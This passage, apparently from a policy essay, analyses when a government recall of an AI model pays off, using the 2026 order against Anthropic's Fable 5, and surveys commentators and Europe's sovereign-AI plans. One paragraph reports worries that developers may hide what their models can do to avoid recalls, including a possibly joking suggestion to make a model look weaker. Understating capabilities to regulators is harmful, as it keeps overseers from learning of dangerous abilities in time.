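| 6 | 0.9 | $10m | $40m |

A recall stops being worthwhile just before the end of the fifth month. If rising dependence were the only change, it would stay worthwhile until well into the ninth. *H* may also grow as attackers learn to use the model, which would keep a recall worthwhile for longer. But if these assumptions are roughly right, a recall is most useful in the first few months, and an authority that takes a year to investigate will often be too late.

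The rule works badly for irreversible harm. An average loss of $500 million a day could mean a steady stream of fraud, or a 1-in-2,000 chance each day of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The rule treats these as equal, even though money lost to fraud can be returned, unlike lives lost in an epidemic. When the possible harm is permanent and very large, officials should be willing to recall a model on weaker evidence than the rule requires, at least for the few days they need to test it.

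Nobody knows *p*, which is another problem. In June officials thought the danger was serious and Anthropic thought there was hardly any. If *p* could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 50%, a recall in the first case prevents between $10 million and $250 million of harm a day, and the rule supports either decision. Whoever estimates *p* then effectively decides whether to recall the model. Estimating *s* is much easier, because testers can give the same requests to other models within hours. Anthropic had done this by the evening of the June order, and government testers could have checked its results over the weekend.

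The rule also assumes that officials must choose between a full recall and nothing. In the third case, suppose the developer could block all security-related work for customers it has not vetted, preventing 80% of the harm at a tenth of the cost. The restriction would prevent $80 million of harm a day and cost $12 million. Partial restrictions will probably remain practical long after a full shutdown has become too expensive.

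### What commentators expect

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* predicted soon after the June order that governments would intervene more often as AI systems became more powerful. It suggested that a government willing to block a model because of its hacking abilities might also stop companies from fully automating AI development. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments should ban superintelligent AI. In a comment quoted in thezvi, he argued that such a ban could come as suddenly as the export order had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, wouldn't say whether the order would turn out well. He disliked that it singled out one company and expected it to be overruled, but thought it might weaken the belief that no government would ever restrain AI companies.

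Others expected more government control but doubted it would make anyone safer. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, predicted "chaotic, unpredictable, and value-destructive outcomes" unless the US adopted a proper legal framework. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) told developers to assume they could lose their flagship products with little warning until Congress acted.

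Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought the order would fail because it was legally doubtful and did so much damage at home. Mowshowitz pointed out that the administration often announces unworkable policies and then quietly withdraws them, and he was almost certain that Fable 5 would return. But he feared that officials might require security clearances for work on advanced models, or take stakes in the companies. Yo Shavit of OpenAI warned that its researchers on visas would probably lose access to internal models within a couple of months.

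By December, the people who expected a quick retreat were right about Fable 5. Shavit's warning does not seem to have come true. The Center for AI Safety's prediction is harder to judge, because no second recall has become public but officials have gained influence in other ways, such as the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the accord that six companies signed in September. Officials will probably keep preferring these methods, which are less disruptive than a recall and attract less attention.

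Mowshowitz worries that recalls give companies a reason to play down what their models can do, since an impressive model might attract an order. Dylan Patel, an analyst of the chip industry, suggested, perhaps as a joke, that OpenAI should make its next model look weaker than it is and take Anthropic's customers. If companies did this, officials would learn about dangerous abilities later, when a recall would be more disruptive and prevent less harm.

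### Models that Washington cannot switch off

The European Commission and Canada had already announced plans to depend less on American technology by 5 June, according to PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). The June order came a week later and gave them a concrete example of the risk of that dependence.

Britain and the EU first tried to get exemptions, according to Chandler (2026) in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*. The EU also asked for a promise of future access. In late June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the AI supply chain. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign and mainly asked for a guarantee that Europe could keep buying advanced chips and using American models. He did not get one, according to Reiners (2026)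 in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*.

Reiners thinks European fears are overblown. In his view, the order was a hasty response to a jailbreak, and if Washington wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without hurting its own most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive. But Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, finds the same facts more worrying, because the allies lost access as a side effect of a domestic dispute and officials hardly considered them. If so, good relations with Washington offer little protection, because the next order may not be about the allies either.

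European researchers disagree about what to do, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own models, because someone else can switch off the American ones at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute believes Europe cannot compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible threats in trade policy. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against relying on open-weight models, because companies may stop publishing them.

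Leicht estimates that a coalition of countries would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive model of its own. More than half of this would pay for computing power, including about 3 million advanced chips. He has generally been sceptical of such projects and says his numbers could be far off, though probably not by a factor of ten. Investments so far are much smaller.

- In October Canada announced that it would buy a stake in the Toronto company Cohere for up to $1.6 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*.
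- Canada also joined the EU's programme for shared supercomputers, which has a budget of €8.2 billion. The EU hopes to raise another €30 billion, mostly from private investors, for seven large AI data centres (Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis* gives both figures).
- In early December the French AI company Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML agreed to expand Europe's computing capacity, but UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* reports that the initiative had no budget or timetable yet.

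By comparison, Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Judith Dada wants Europe to support its own developers and also bargain for access. She writes in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot* that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing power, while the United States has more than 75%.

European businesses have not waited for home-grown models. Francesca Musiani of the French research centre CNRS told Raconteur that most of them still put productivity and performance ahead of independence. They can get some independence more cheaply from Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Reiners thinks these may be irresistible, even though the EU has become more wary of Chinese technology.

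If Europe builds a competitive hosted model, the European Commission could still recall it in the EU under the AI Act, but the United States could not have it switched off worldwide. Governments would then have to cooperate to take a dangerous ability off the market. Clubic reports that Canada has proposed an international council for the most advanced models, based on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. If European companies move to open-weight models instead, no government can recall the models they use.

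Reiners suggests that the US could calm its allies by guaranteeing them access to American AI. With an unconditional guarantee, the US would give up its power to recall a dangerous model abroad. But it could promise that allies will lose access only when Americans do, and only for reasons it publishes. Officials could still have recalled Fable 5 under such a promise, though they would have had to tell Ottawa and Brussels why.
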